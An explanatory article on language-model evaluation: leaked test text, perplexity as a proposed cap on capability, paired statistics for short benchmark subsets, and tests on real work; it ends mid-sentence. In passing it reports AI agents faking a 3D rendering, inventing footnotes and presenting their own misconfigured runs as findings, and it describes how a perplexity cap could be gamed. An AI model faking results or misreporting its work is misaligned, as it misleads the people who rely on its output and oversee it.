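Leaked text is as much of a problem as leaked questions. If a model has memorized 5% of a test text and predicts that part almost perfectly, its loss falls from 0.80 to about 0.76 with no gain in ability. Private text such as OpenAI's code avoids this, but outsiders can't check the result.

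Outsiders usually can't measure the loss of commercial models, because most companies don't provide token probabilities. Loss also works best as a measure of the base model, because later training teaches a model to write helpful answers and can make it worse at predicting ordinary text. Ivanov could include only models whose developers had also released the base model. Loss is therefore not much use to a customer choosing between two commercial chatbots. It is far more useful to a developer comparing checkpoints from one training run, since the tokens and the text stay the same and every probability is available.

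### Perplexity as a limit on capability

Pachocki wants to use the measure for more than research. He proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. A week later, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took up the idea and called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

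A limit on how low a model's loss may go gives developers a reason to make the loss look too high, whereas a leaderboard gives them a reason to make it look too low. Raising the loss is easy. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A milder version would be harder to notice. If a model gives one token in 200 a probability a billion times too low, each of those tokens adds 20.7 to the total surprise, and the average rises by 0.10. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would appear to have a loss of 0.78.

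Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors would catch the crude tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly retraining a model to bring out hidden abilities. They are less sure about cases where it is unclear what counts as cheating, such as when a developer switches to predicting several tokens at once. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives, which is probably true if the developer is acting in good faith. Kaplan's objection applies to honest developers too, because ordinary choices about the training setup or test format can change the result.

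According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki acknowledges several difficulties, one of which is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach on a text that is partly unpredictable. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.30, the same drop removes only about a sixth. A regulator therefore can't judge the size of an improvement from the loss alone. Nor did anybody predict which abilities would appear at which loss, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's chart.

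The most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining does not restrict the rest of training. Ivanov estimates that the best downloadable models gained 13.3 index points a year, 6.9 of which would have come without any improvement in loss. If that holds for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because companies would move money and staff into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this could be the more dangerous path. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also notes Anthropic's concern that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit rose.

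Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal as part of a wider agreement, in which an independent body would measure models on a shared text. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Overall capability has to be measured with benchmark scores, which would bring back the leaked questions and marking faults that make predicting plain text an attractive alternative.

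## How can we check that a cheaper test agrees with the full one?

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 items. Only the first model is right on 60 of them, and only the second is right on 40, so the first leads by 2 percentage points. Only the 100 items on which their results differ can show whether that lead is due to chance, as when comparing two versions of one model.

### Comparing two models on the same items

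A paired comparison scores each item +1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the gap, and

standard error of the gap = √( (share of items on which the models disagree − gap²) / n )

In the example, the paired standard error is √((0.10 − 0.02²) / 1,000) = 0.010, or 1.0 points. If both models score about 70%, treating their scores as independent would give √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0205, or 2.05 points. The 2-point lead is therefore about two standard errors in a paired comparison, but only about one if the evaluator ignores the pairing.

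Now suppose the evaluator runs only a random 100 of the items. The paired standard error rises to 3.2 points, which is larger than the gap. The first model would still score higher in about 69% of samples, but the two would tie in 11% and the second would score higher in 20%.

Pairing needs only the answers that the evaluator already has. It helps to the extent that both models fail the same items. Miller recommends that developers publish the score difference between each pair of models with its paired standard error, and the correlation between their item scores. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the benefit on 40 pairs of models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard. The formula for independent scores typically required 2.15 times as many items as a paired test. In the example, pairing cuts the number of items needed about fourfold, so those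 two models are more alike than most pairs.

Standard calculators for planning a test can lead users to choose too few items. Suppose two models have accuracies of 65% and 60% and their item scores have a correlation of 0.3. A paired test needs 1,028 items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kotawala found that three common formulas and tools lead to an answer of 515 if the user multiplies their result by one minus the correlation. That result is the number of items for one model, so this shortcut leaves out the noise from the other.

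### The smallest gap a test can detect

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a test would probably find, which by convention means an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. Rearranging the formula for detecting a decline in one model, with a larger constant because either model could be ahead, gives

minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.80 × √( share of items on which the models disagree / n )

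The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. With 10% disagreement, 1,000 items are enough to detect a gap of 2.8 points, and about 1,950 are needed to detect a gap of 2 points. The lead of 60 to 40 is borderline, since 100 fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly 5.7% of the time.

Full benchmarks often fail this standard too. Kotawala compared each of the top ten models on one MMLU-Pro leaderboard with the next one down. In four of the nine comparisons, the observed gap was smaller than 2.80 standard errors, even with all 12,032 items. Allowing for correlation between items in the same subject raised the number to six. This adjustment matters more for conclusions about other subjects than for conclusions about only the benchmark's own 14 subjects.

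The problem is worse on tests graded by a judge model. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), Anand calculated minimum detectable differences of 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The median of 60 improvements from published papers was 0.28 points. All 17 of the improvements on MT-Bench, a chatbot test, were too small for that test to detect reliably.

When two models' scores on the full benchmark are too close to distinguish reliably, their order could be due to chance, so a short test that reverses it isn't necessarily wrong. An evaluator should therefore judge a short test mainly on pairs of models whose scores clearly differ on the full benchmark.

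### What rank correlation and average error leave out

Suppose 40 models form 20 close pairs, with large gaps between pairs. A short test correctly orders any two models from different pairs but is no better than a coin toss within each pair. It reverses about 10 of the 780 possible comparisons, so its Kendall's tau is about 0.97. Despite this high score, the test would not help a customer choose between the two models in a pair.

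Tau is high in this example because most comparisons are easy. Adding very weak models to the study would raise tau further without making the test better at separating models of similar ability. The same test can have a low tau if all the models are similar.

The mean absolute error has a different weakness, since it also counts errors that shift every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), Ling, Zhong and colleagues show that much of a random subset's error is common to all models. Models tend to fail the same items, so if a subset contains too many easy ones, nearly every score comes out too high. Testing more models on the same subset doesn't average this error away.

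### The minimum detectable ability difference

In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025), Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta proposed a measure that avoids both problems. They group pairs of models by the gap between their full-benchmark scores, in half-point steps, and calculate how often the short test puts the better model ahead in each group. The minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD) is the smallest gap at which this happens at least 80% of the time. A short test with an MDAD of 5 reaches that threshold for models 5 points apart, but not for models 2 points apart.

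The 80% comes from the convention for the minimum detectable difference, but this requirement is much weaker because the better model only has to be ahead, not significantly ahead. For a large benchmark, that takes a gap of about 0.84 standard errors instead of 2.80, so the test needs roughly a tenth as many items. In the opening example, about 190 of the 1,000 items would be enough. The evaluator would still have up to a one-in-five chance of not finding the better model ahead.

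Yauney and colleagues used stored results from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard to compare two kinds of random sampling with four methods of selecting items, including Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks. In each of 50 trials, they split the models at random into source and target groups, split the benchmark in half, and chose the subset from one half. The table shows the smallest gap between two models at which any method could rank them reliably with 10 items.

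| Benchmark | Items | Models | Range of scores (%) | Smallest gap with 10 items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10,631 | 366 | 27–76 | 3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 470 | 10–59 | 3.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks) | 5,761 | 470 | 25–75 | 6 |
| GPQA (full version) | 448 | 470 | 21–45 | 6.5 |

(For BIG-Bench Hard, the paper's abstract gives 4 points instead of 6.)

These results come from the best method, Anchor Points, with 300 source models to learn from, which is more than most evaluators have. Most methods did far worse. On MMLU, 10 items chosen by tinyBenchmarks had an MDAD of 12.5 points, and 10 random items had an MDAD of 20 points.

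Ties may explain part of its lead over random sampling, because the measure counts a tie as a failure and ties are common on very short tests. Two models that are 4 points apart and disagree on 30% of items would tie on 10 random items about 23% of the time. A method that weights items unequally rarely produces a tie, even if the weights contain little information about which model is better.

The study also shows the limits of rank correlation. With 10 items, Anchor Points had a tau of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, but an MDAD of about 6 points on both. Tau is probably lower on GPQA because models' scores span only 24 points there, compared with 50 on BIG-Bench Hard, so fewer pairs of models are easy to rank.

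### When random sampling catches up

The advantage of selecting items over sampling them at random disappears as the subset grows. At around 250 items, random sampling did about as well as the other methods on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and every method had an MDAD of 2 points or less. On GPQA the same happened at 200 items, but a test of that length is not short, since it uses nearly half of the benchmark's 448 items.

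With 1,000 items, Anchor Points had become the worst method. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of its clusters then contained a single item, while the largest tenth contained half of all items, so a few answers had to represent a large part of the benchmark.

Models of the same size are harder to rank because their scores are closer together. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters, all fine-tuned to follow instructions. On MMLU-Pro, 51% of the pairs differed by 5 points or less. With 25 items, every method had an MDAD of at least 5, so they conclude that a test this short is unlikely to preserve the order of these pairs. It would still get many of them right, but less reliably than the 80% rule requires. Even with 1,000 items, most methods had an MDAD of 2 points, and 21% of the pairs differed by no more than that.

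A short test may identify a clear leader but misorder the models in the middle of the ranking. In this group, about two thirds of the top model's comparisons involved gaps larger than the MDAD for a 25-item test, compared with a third for a model in the middle.

Yauney and colleagues also checked whether subsets chosen from one half of a benchmark could predict rankings on the other half. The subsets worked almost as well there, so the methods hadn't merely adapted to particular questions. But the target models always came from the same pool as the source models, and an evaluator usually wants to test a new model, which may be better than any in the pool.

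### Predicting stronger models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods for predicting a model's full benchmark score from up to 50 of its answers. They used 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each.

The first experiment used a random three quarters of the models as source models to predict the scores of the rest. The second used the worst half as source models and the best 30% as targets. Both experiments were repeated 100 times. The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points for six of the methods.

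| Method | Targets similar to source models | Targets stronger than source models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 |

On similar models, applying ridge regression to random items reduced the error by an average of 37% across benchmarks compared with taking a plain average. Searching through 10,000 random subsets increased the reduction to only 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the full score matters more than choosing the items carefully.

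On stronger models, regression had about three times the error of the plain average. To see why, suppose the source models score around 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A score on 50 random items has a standard error of 6.9 points, so if a source model gets 50% on the subset, much of its lead over the 40% average is probably luck. A regression fitted to these models therefore keeps only about a third of any difference from 40%. That is sensible for the source models, but for a new model whose true score and subset score are both 70%, it would predict about 50%.

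Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks lost less accuracy. Both rely partly on a weighted average of the target model's own answers, which can be much higher than the source models' scores. But neither beat plain random sampling on average.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a more detailed analysis, which measured how often each target model was right and wrong on the same items as the source models, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. In most of the benchmarks, regression on random items predicted scores less accurately for target models that were less similar to the source models. The error of a plain average over random items showed no such trend, because that average doesn't depend on other models.

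### The corrected estimator

The one method that consistently improved on random sampling was augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW. It uses the source models to correct for the difficulty of the sample. First, the evaluator draws random items and runs the target model on them. A ridge regression then learns to predict the target's result on each of these items from the source models' results on the same item. Since the source models have answered everything, the regression can also predict the target's result on every other item. Finally,

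corrected score = score on the sample + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on the other items − average prediction on the sample)

Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 items and the target answers 70% of a 50-item sample correctly. The predictions average 70% on the sample and 66% on the other 950 items, which suggests the sample was slightly too easy. The corrected score is 70 + 0.95 × (66 − 70) = 66.2%.

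This works on stronger models because the correction depends only on the difference between two averages. If the regression's predictions are all 10 points too low, the error cancels out. If the predictions are useless, the difference will be close to zero on average, so the estimate stays near the plain sample score. Prediction-powered inference uses the same idea to correct a judge model with a few human grades.

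The gains are modest because they depend on how well the regression predicts individual items. If r is the correlation between the predictions and the target's actual results, then for a small sample from a large benchmark

error of the corrected estimator ≈ error of random sampling × √(1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.5, the error falls by only 13%. Zhang and colleagues found an average reduction of 30% on similar models and 12.6% on stronger ones, which by this formula correspond to correlations of about 0.7 and 0.5. Source models are less helpful for predicting which items a much stronger model will fail, because they fail most of the hard items themselves.

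A 12.6% reduction is about what an evaluator would get by running 65 random items instead of 50. With 200 items per model, the advantage on stronger models was 2.3%. The method also requires source models' results on every item, and an evaluator who would have to pay for those would spend less by running a few more random items.

Zhang and colleagues argue that no method beats random sampling with twice as many items, even on similar models. Their averages don't quite support this. On similar models, the best regression method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 items, while random sampling had an error of 3.3 with 100. The claim is close to true at twice those sizes, where the best method had an error of 2.0 points with 100 items and random sampling had an error of 2.1 with 200.

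### Did later methods solve the problem?

Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test on stronger models with their own selection and regression method. They kept to 30 source models and a tenth of the items. In the harder tests, the target models were again the best 30%, but the source models came from either the worst half or the worst 70%.

| Method | Error, similar models (points) | Error, sources from worst half | Error, sources from worst 70% | Tau, similar models | Tau, sources from worst half |
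|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues' method | 1.5 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 1.9 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Plain average of random items | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The method that worked best on models similar to the source models was one of the worst on stronger ones, where it put about 24% of model pairs in the wrong order, twice as many as random sampling. This is partly because it selects items of medium difficulty for the source models, and a much stronger model gets most of those right. AIPW had the lowest error, but its confidence interval overlapped with that of random sampling. Using the worst 70% of models as sources closed the ability gap between source and target models, but the first method's error was still more than twice that of random sampling.

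Other groups report that their methods work on newer models. Maia Polo and colleagues tested tinyBenchmarks on models from the three months after its source models and found little change in its error. *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) picks the items on which source models' answers differ most and predicts the full score from the probabilities that the target model gives to each answer option. Its source models were published before January 13, 2024, and its target models came later. With 100 MMLU items, its average error was 1.07 points, compared with 3.45 for random sampling.

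In *DISCO*, Rubinstein and colleagues call a split by score "an artificial stress test" and consider a split by date more realistic. This is reasonable, because evaluators usually have results from some strong models, and most new models aren't better than all of them. But a leaderboard of downloadable models receives many small and average models every month, so a test on newer models may include few that are stronger than the source models. *DISCO* doesn't report separate results for those stronger models.

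When DISCO uses a random forest, which gives its best predictions, it will underestimate any new model that outperforms every source model, however many test items are used. A random forest averages the scores of source models with similar answers, and that average can't be higher than the best source model's score. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the population of models are the method's main limitation and suggest regular retraining. DISCO also needs many source models. With only 30, its rank correlation was 0.844, below the 0.916 of plain random sampling.

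Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose models by release date, testing BenchPress on newer ones. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) explicitly assumes that a new model's answers resemble those of models with known scores.

The choice of baseline can make results on newer models look better than they are. Smola measures how much better predictions are than guessing the older models' average. Suppose older models average 40% on a benchmark and a new one scores 80%. A prediction of 70% is off by 10 points and the guess is off by 40, so the prediction appears to explain 94% of the variation. Comparing the prediction with one from a random sample of questions of the same cost would be much more informative.

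Ling, Zhong and colleagues tested new models and strong models separately. Their method, BestRand, draws 128 random subsets and keeps the one on which five source models' scores are closest to their scores on a larger pool of items. A new model's predicted score is its average on that subset. The table shows the mean absolute errors.

| Method | Older models to newer | Weaker models to stronger |
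|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| BestRand | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Anchor Points | 8.2 | 5.6 |

BestRand stayed accurate on stronger models because it only rejects samples that are unusually easy or hard, and doesn't use the source models to predict scores. The other methods were probably at a disadvantage because the main experiments used only five source models, and methods that learn from past results usually need more.

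BestRand's gains are also small relative to their cost. On text benchmarks, with a fifth of the items, it reduced the error from 2.1 to 1.7 points. A random sample of about 27% of the items would reach the same error. Running the five source models on the pool costs as much as four full runs of the benchmark, so an evaluator who has to pay for those runs would need to test more than 50 new models before BestRand became cheaper than the larger random sample.

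### A procedure for checking a short test

These results suggest a procedure that doesn't depend on which short test the evaluator prefers.

1. **State the decision and the gap that matters.** Suppose a company will switch to a new model only if it is at least 3 points better, and a pilot run shows that the two models disagree on 15% of items. The formula for the minimum detectable difference gives about 1,300 items. If only a 6-point improvement would justify switching, about 330 are enough. A developer who just wants to catch a failed training run may need far fewer.

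2. **Hold out the newest and the strongest models.** The evaluator builds the short test without them, then predicts their scores and compares the predictions with the full results. Splitting by date alone can miss the problem, so the strongest models need their own check. The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. If the predictions for the best models are nearly all too low, the method is pulling them towards the source models' average. The evaluator should also calculate how often the short test ranks pairs correctly at the gap that matters, instead of relying on a single rank correlation.

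3. **Compare with random sampling at equal cost.** The cost includes any source runs that the evaluator has to pay for. One random subset may be lucky or unlucky, so the comparison should use at least 100 of them and report the bad draws as well as the average. Simulating these draws from stored results is free.

4. **Keep the prompts, judge and harness fixed.** All of the scores that Yauney and colleagues used for a given benchmark came from one leaderboard, so their limits don't allow for a change in procedure. If the harness changes, the evaluator can rerun a few source models on the subset, and has to rebuild the short test if their scores move. With a new judge model, it may be enough to regrade stored answers. The order of the answers matters as well when a judge compares them in pairs. Anand found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which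 is more than the typical improvement claimed in published comparisons of this kind.

5. **Run the full benchmark at intervals.** One sensible rule is to do so for every tenth model, and whenever a model scores higher on the subset than any source model did. A few successful checks don't prove much. If ten full runs in a row fall within the accepted error, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. The new results can also serve as source data. *DualEval* (2026), which found that the most informative tenth of items could reproduce a full ranking with a correlation of at least 0.95, recommends choosing the items again as models improve.

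6. **Leave close pairs undecided.** If the gap on the short test is less than about two paired standard errors, the evaluator can report a tie or run the remaining items for those two models only. With many models, the threshold has to be stricter. Among ten equally good models, about two of the 45 pairs would differ significantly by chance. Some pairs will remain undecided after the full benchmark. The company in the first step could then choose the cheaper model, or try both on its own work.

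## Do benchmark scores track what models can do in real work?

Suppose scores on a short test have a correlation of 0.98 with scores on the full benchmark, and full-benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.6 with how well models do a certain job. The short test's correlation with job performance must then lie between 0.43 and 0.75. If the short test correlated perfectly with the full benchmark, its correlation with job performance would be 0.6. Checking whether benchmark scores are related to job performance requires looking at how well models do the job.

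### From a score to a claim about ability

Suppose a software company reads that a model repaired 80% of the faults in a coding benchmark, and concludes that the model can take over its bug reports. That conclusion rests on four steps, each of which can fail:

1. **From the marks to correct answers.** The marks have to reflect whether the repairs were any good. In SWE-bench Verified, some tests rejected correct repairs.
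2. **From these items to others like them.** The model has to do about as well on similar faults that aren't in the benchmark. The standard error covers this step, provided the answers haven't leaked.
3. **From items of this kind to the job.** A benchmark item comes with a written report and a fault that someone has already fixed. An employee may also have to find out what the customer meant, or notice that the software is working as intended.
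4. **From the job to the decision.** If nobody can tell which 80% of the repairs are sound, a programmer has to check them all, which may take as long as doing the work.

The third step is the main concern of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review led by Andrew Bean, examined 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Around half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear definition of it. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, using items that are easy to get, such as old exam questions. The AIME mathematics competition, for example, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are manageable by hand, and a high score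 is poor evidence that a model can handle awkward numbers. The review ends with a checklist for benchmark builders.

The problem is worst for claims about general ability. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) object to treating a finite set of tasks as a measure of "language understanding" in general, though not to benchmarks as such. They compare benchmarks used this way to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the world but contains only an arbitrary selection of things.

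### When rankings hold though scores do not

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who coauthored the study that tried short tests on stronger models, has written a book on why benchmarks have been useful despite their flaws. In an October 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, he called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

Benchmarks have succeeded partly because researchers often need only the order of the models. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The old scores overstated accuracy on new images but were still a good guide to which design was better. Correcting the answers in Humanity's Last Exam raised the scores but likewise hardly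 changed the ranking.

A fault in a benchmark preserves the ranking of models if it affects them all about equally. Training for the test affects them unequally, because some developers do much more of it than others. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training on GSM8K's official training set raised a small model's score from 20% to 35%. A model that scored 30% without such training would rank above the small model before the training and below it afterwards, although the small model had become only slightly better at mathematics.

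*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes training every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it. On MMLU and GSM8K, newer models had outscored older ones trained with similar amounts of computation, but most of that lead disappeared after this shared training. The method gives a fairer comparison of what models can learn, but it is less helpful to a customer, who gets the model as the developer trained it. Outsiders also often can't retrain a commercial model.

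Comparing a public test with a private version of it can show whether a ranking holds. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, has realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a report or preparing a spreadsheet. Mercor, a company that sells data to AI developers, extended GDPval with private tasks.

| Model | Public GDPval (%) | Mercor's version (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 | 13.3 |
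| Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 | 27.4 |

Fable 5 went from last to first, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.2. The other four models were within 1.5 points of each other on the public test, so their order there meant little. Their larger drops could come from training on the public tasks or similar ones. But the private tasks may also be harder in ways that suit Fable 5, and we can't tell from these scores which explanation is right.

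### Testing models on an employer's own work

Some researchers think better benchmarks won't be enough. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that automatic grading limits benchmarks to clean, self-contained tasks. Its main example is GDPval, on which GPT-5.2 matched human experts while AI's effect on the economy remained small. This gap is weak evidence against the benchmark, because companies may take years to adopt a tool that already works. The essay proposes giving models tasks that people do at work and judging the results as an employer would.

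Its author, the researcher Anson Ho, tried this with three tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model, but many of its forecasts differed greatly from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still had so many small errors after about forty comments that Ho would have preferred to start again. ChatGPT Atlas copied another article into a publishing system but made up the footnotes. This was more a demonstration than a measurement, because there were only three tasks and Ho, the person being replaced, was the only judge.

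Epoch AI then made it into a regular evaluation. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October 2026 round, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help.

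People graded the work against the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees, and a model's score is the share of criteria it met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that even 65% is a failure, because an employee who handed in such work would have to redo it. The criteria also differ in difficulty, and an experiment can meet many of them and still be worthless because of one mistake. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing.

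The November round included newer models. The table lists results from both rounds alongside each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index scores come from Mantell and Stewart and from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Round | Model | Capabilities Index | Epoch AI's own tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65 |
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65 |
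| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82 |

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were nearly tied on the index but 17 points apart on the tasks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings.

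### How much can 11 tasks show?

If the November round also had 11 tasks, chance could explain the 17-point gap only if the gap varied widely between tasks. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap has a standard error of 20 / √11 ≈ 6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is about 9 points and the result is inconclusive. Several tasks also come from the same area of work, so together they provide less evidence than 11 independent tasks would.

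The lack of successes does not rule out that models can do some of these tasks. A model that could do 24% of such tasks to the required standard would still fail all 11 about 5% of the time. Epoch AI also removes tasks that models have mastered. For example, Hong and colleagues dropped a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. The result therefore applies only to the remaining tasks, and an estimate of how much of Epoch AI's work models can do would have to include the charts too.

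Employers are well placed to grade the work because they would have to use it, but their taste becomes part of the score. Fable 5.1 lost credit for a cluttered graphic where Epoch AI's designer had made a simple one, and another employer might have minded less. Graders who recognize a model's style may also mark it more strictly or more kindly. Having a second person grade a sample without knowing who did the work would show how much of the 17 points depends on the grader. A judge model would be a poor substitute for a human grader because the tested models preferred their own output to better work by people.

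### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work, with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the score, called the automation rate, as the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

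| Published | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The agents' first results differed by too few projects to rank them with much confidence. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%, or two projects, against six for Manus. The November result is much more conclusive, with a standard error of about 3 points. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21% in the same comparison, so Fable 5.2's lead can't be due to chance. But these figures come from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, and a company has reason to choose tests and settings that suit its new model.

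The rise comes from both better models and a stronger harness, which the Center for AI Safety used for the mid-2026 models but not the first ones. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and a second agent that criticizes the work as a demanding client would. This is a fair test of what agents can do with good tools, but someone using a plain chatbot should expect worse results.

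Evaluators can't easily automate the grading either. GPT-5.5 faked a rendering in one project, and the only way to catch it was to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry. A judge model that couldn't do the project would probably have missed the fake.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tests whether an AI-written change is good enough for a project's maintainers to merge (add to the project). According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers helped build the first version, at about 40 hours per task. They wrote criteria for each task, and they would reject outright any change that failed a criterion marked as a "blocker".

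Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how the next version is scored. Hidden tests check whether the code works, and further criteria cover style, the project's conventions and damage to existing features. A run that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other run scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Each task's score is the average of five runs. A model that fails a blocker in two runs and scores 80% in the other three therefore gets 48%, although 60% of its runs cleared every blocker.

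In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. If version 2.0 keeps the same marking rule, at least 49.1% of the model's changes had no blockers, since a passing run can't score more than 100%. The test applies criteria that maintainers wrote beforehand, so the score doesn't mean that maintainers merged half of the changes.

The criteria catch bad code that tests alone would let through. Cognition reports that FrontierCode wrongly passes 81% fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro. But Cognition sells its own coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in which agents look good. Epoch AI reviewed version 1.1 of FrontierCode and gave it the verdict "Not enough info".

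### Realistic tests can disagree

As of 25 November 2026, two realistic tests had different winners. Fable 5.2 was well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's tasks, but Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

Both results may be right. GDPx covers fields where its makers expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading, and leaves out fields such as government and real estate. Epoch AI tests models on the work of a small research group. Even within GDPx, Astra was weak at software engineering, so a software company that chose a model by the overall ranking could choose badly. Realistic tasks shorten the third step from score to claim, but only for people who do similar work.

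The marking rule matters as much as the choice of tasks. AA-Briefcase consists of 91 office tasks built from emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. A model that has an 82% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria will meet all 20 only 2% of the time. To meet them all half the time, it would need a nearly 97% chance on each. The share of criteria met is the more useful measure for a client who can fix small faults, while a client who wants finished work needs the share of tasks on which the model met every criterion.

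### Using an expensive test to check a cheap one

Realistic tests are too slow and expensive for everyday use. FrontierCode's 150 original tasks took about 6,000 hours to prepare, at 40 hours each, which would cost $360,000 at $60 an hour. One run of the Remote Labor Index can take up to 5,760 hours of computing time, and people must then examine 240 sets of files. A developer can't do this for every checkpoint, but can use a cheap benchmark for routine tests and occasionally run a realistic one to check that the cheap benchmark's scores still track performance on real work.

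The check starts with a group of models that have taken both tests. A simple formula for the relationship is

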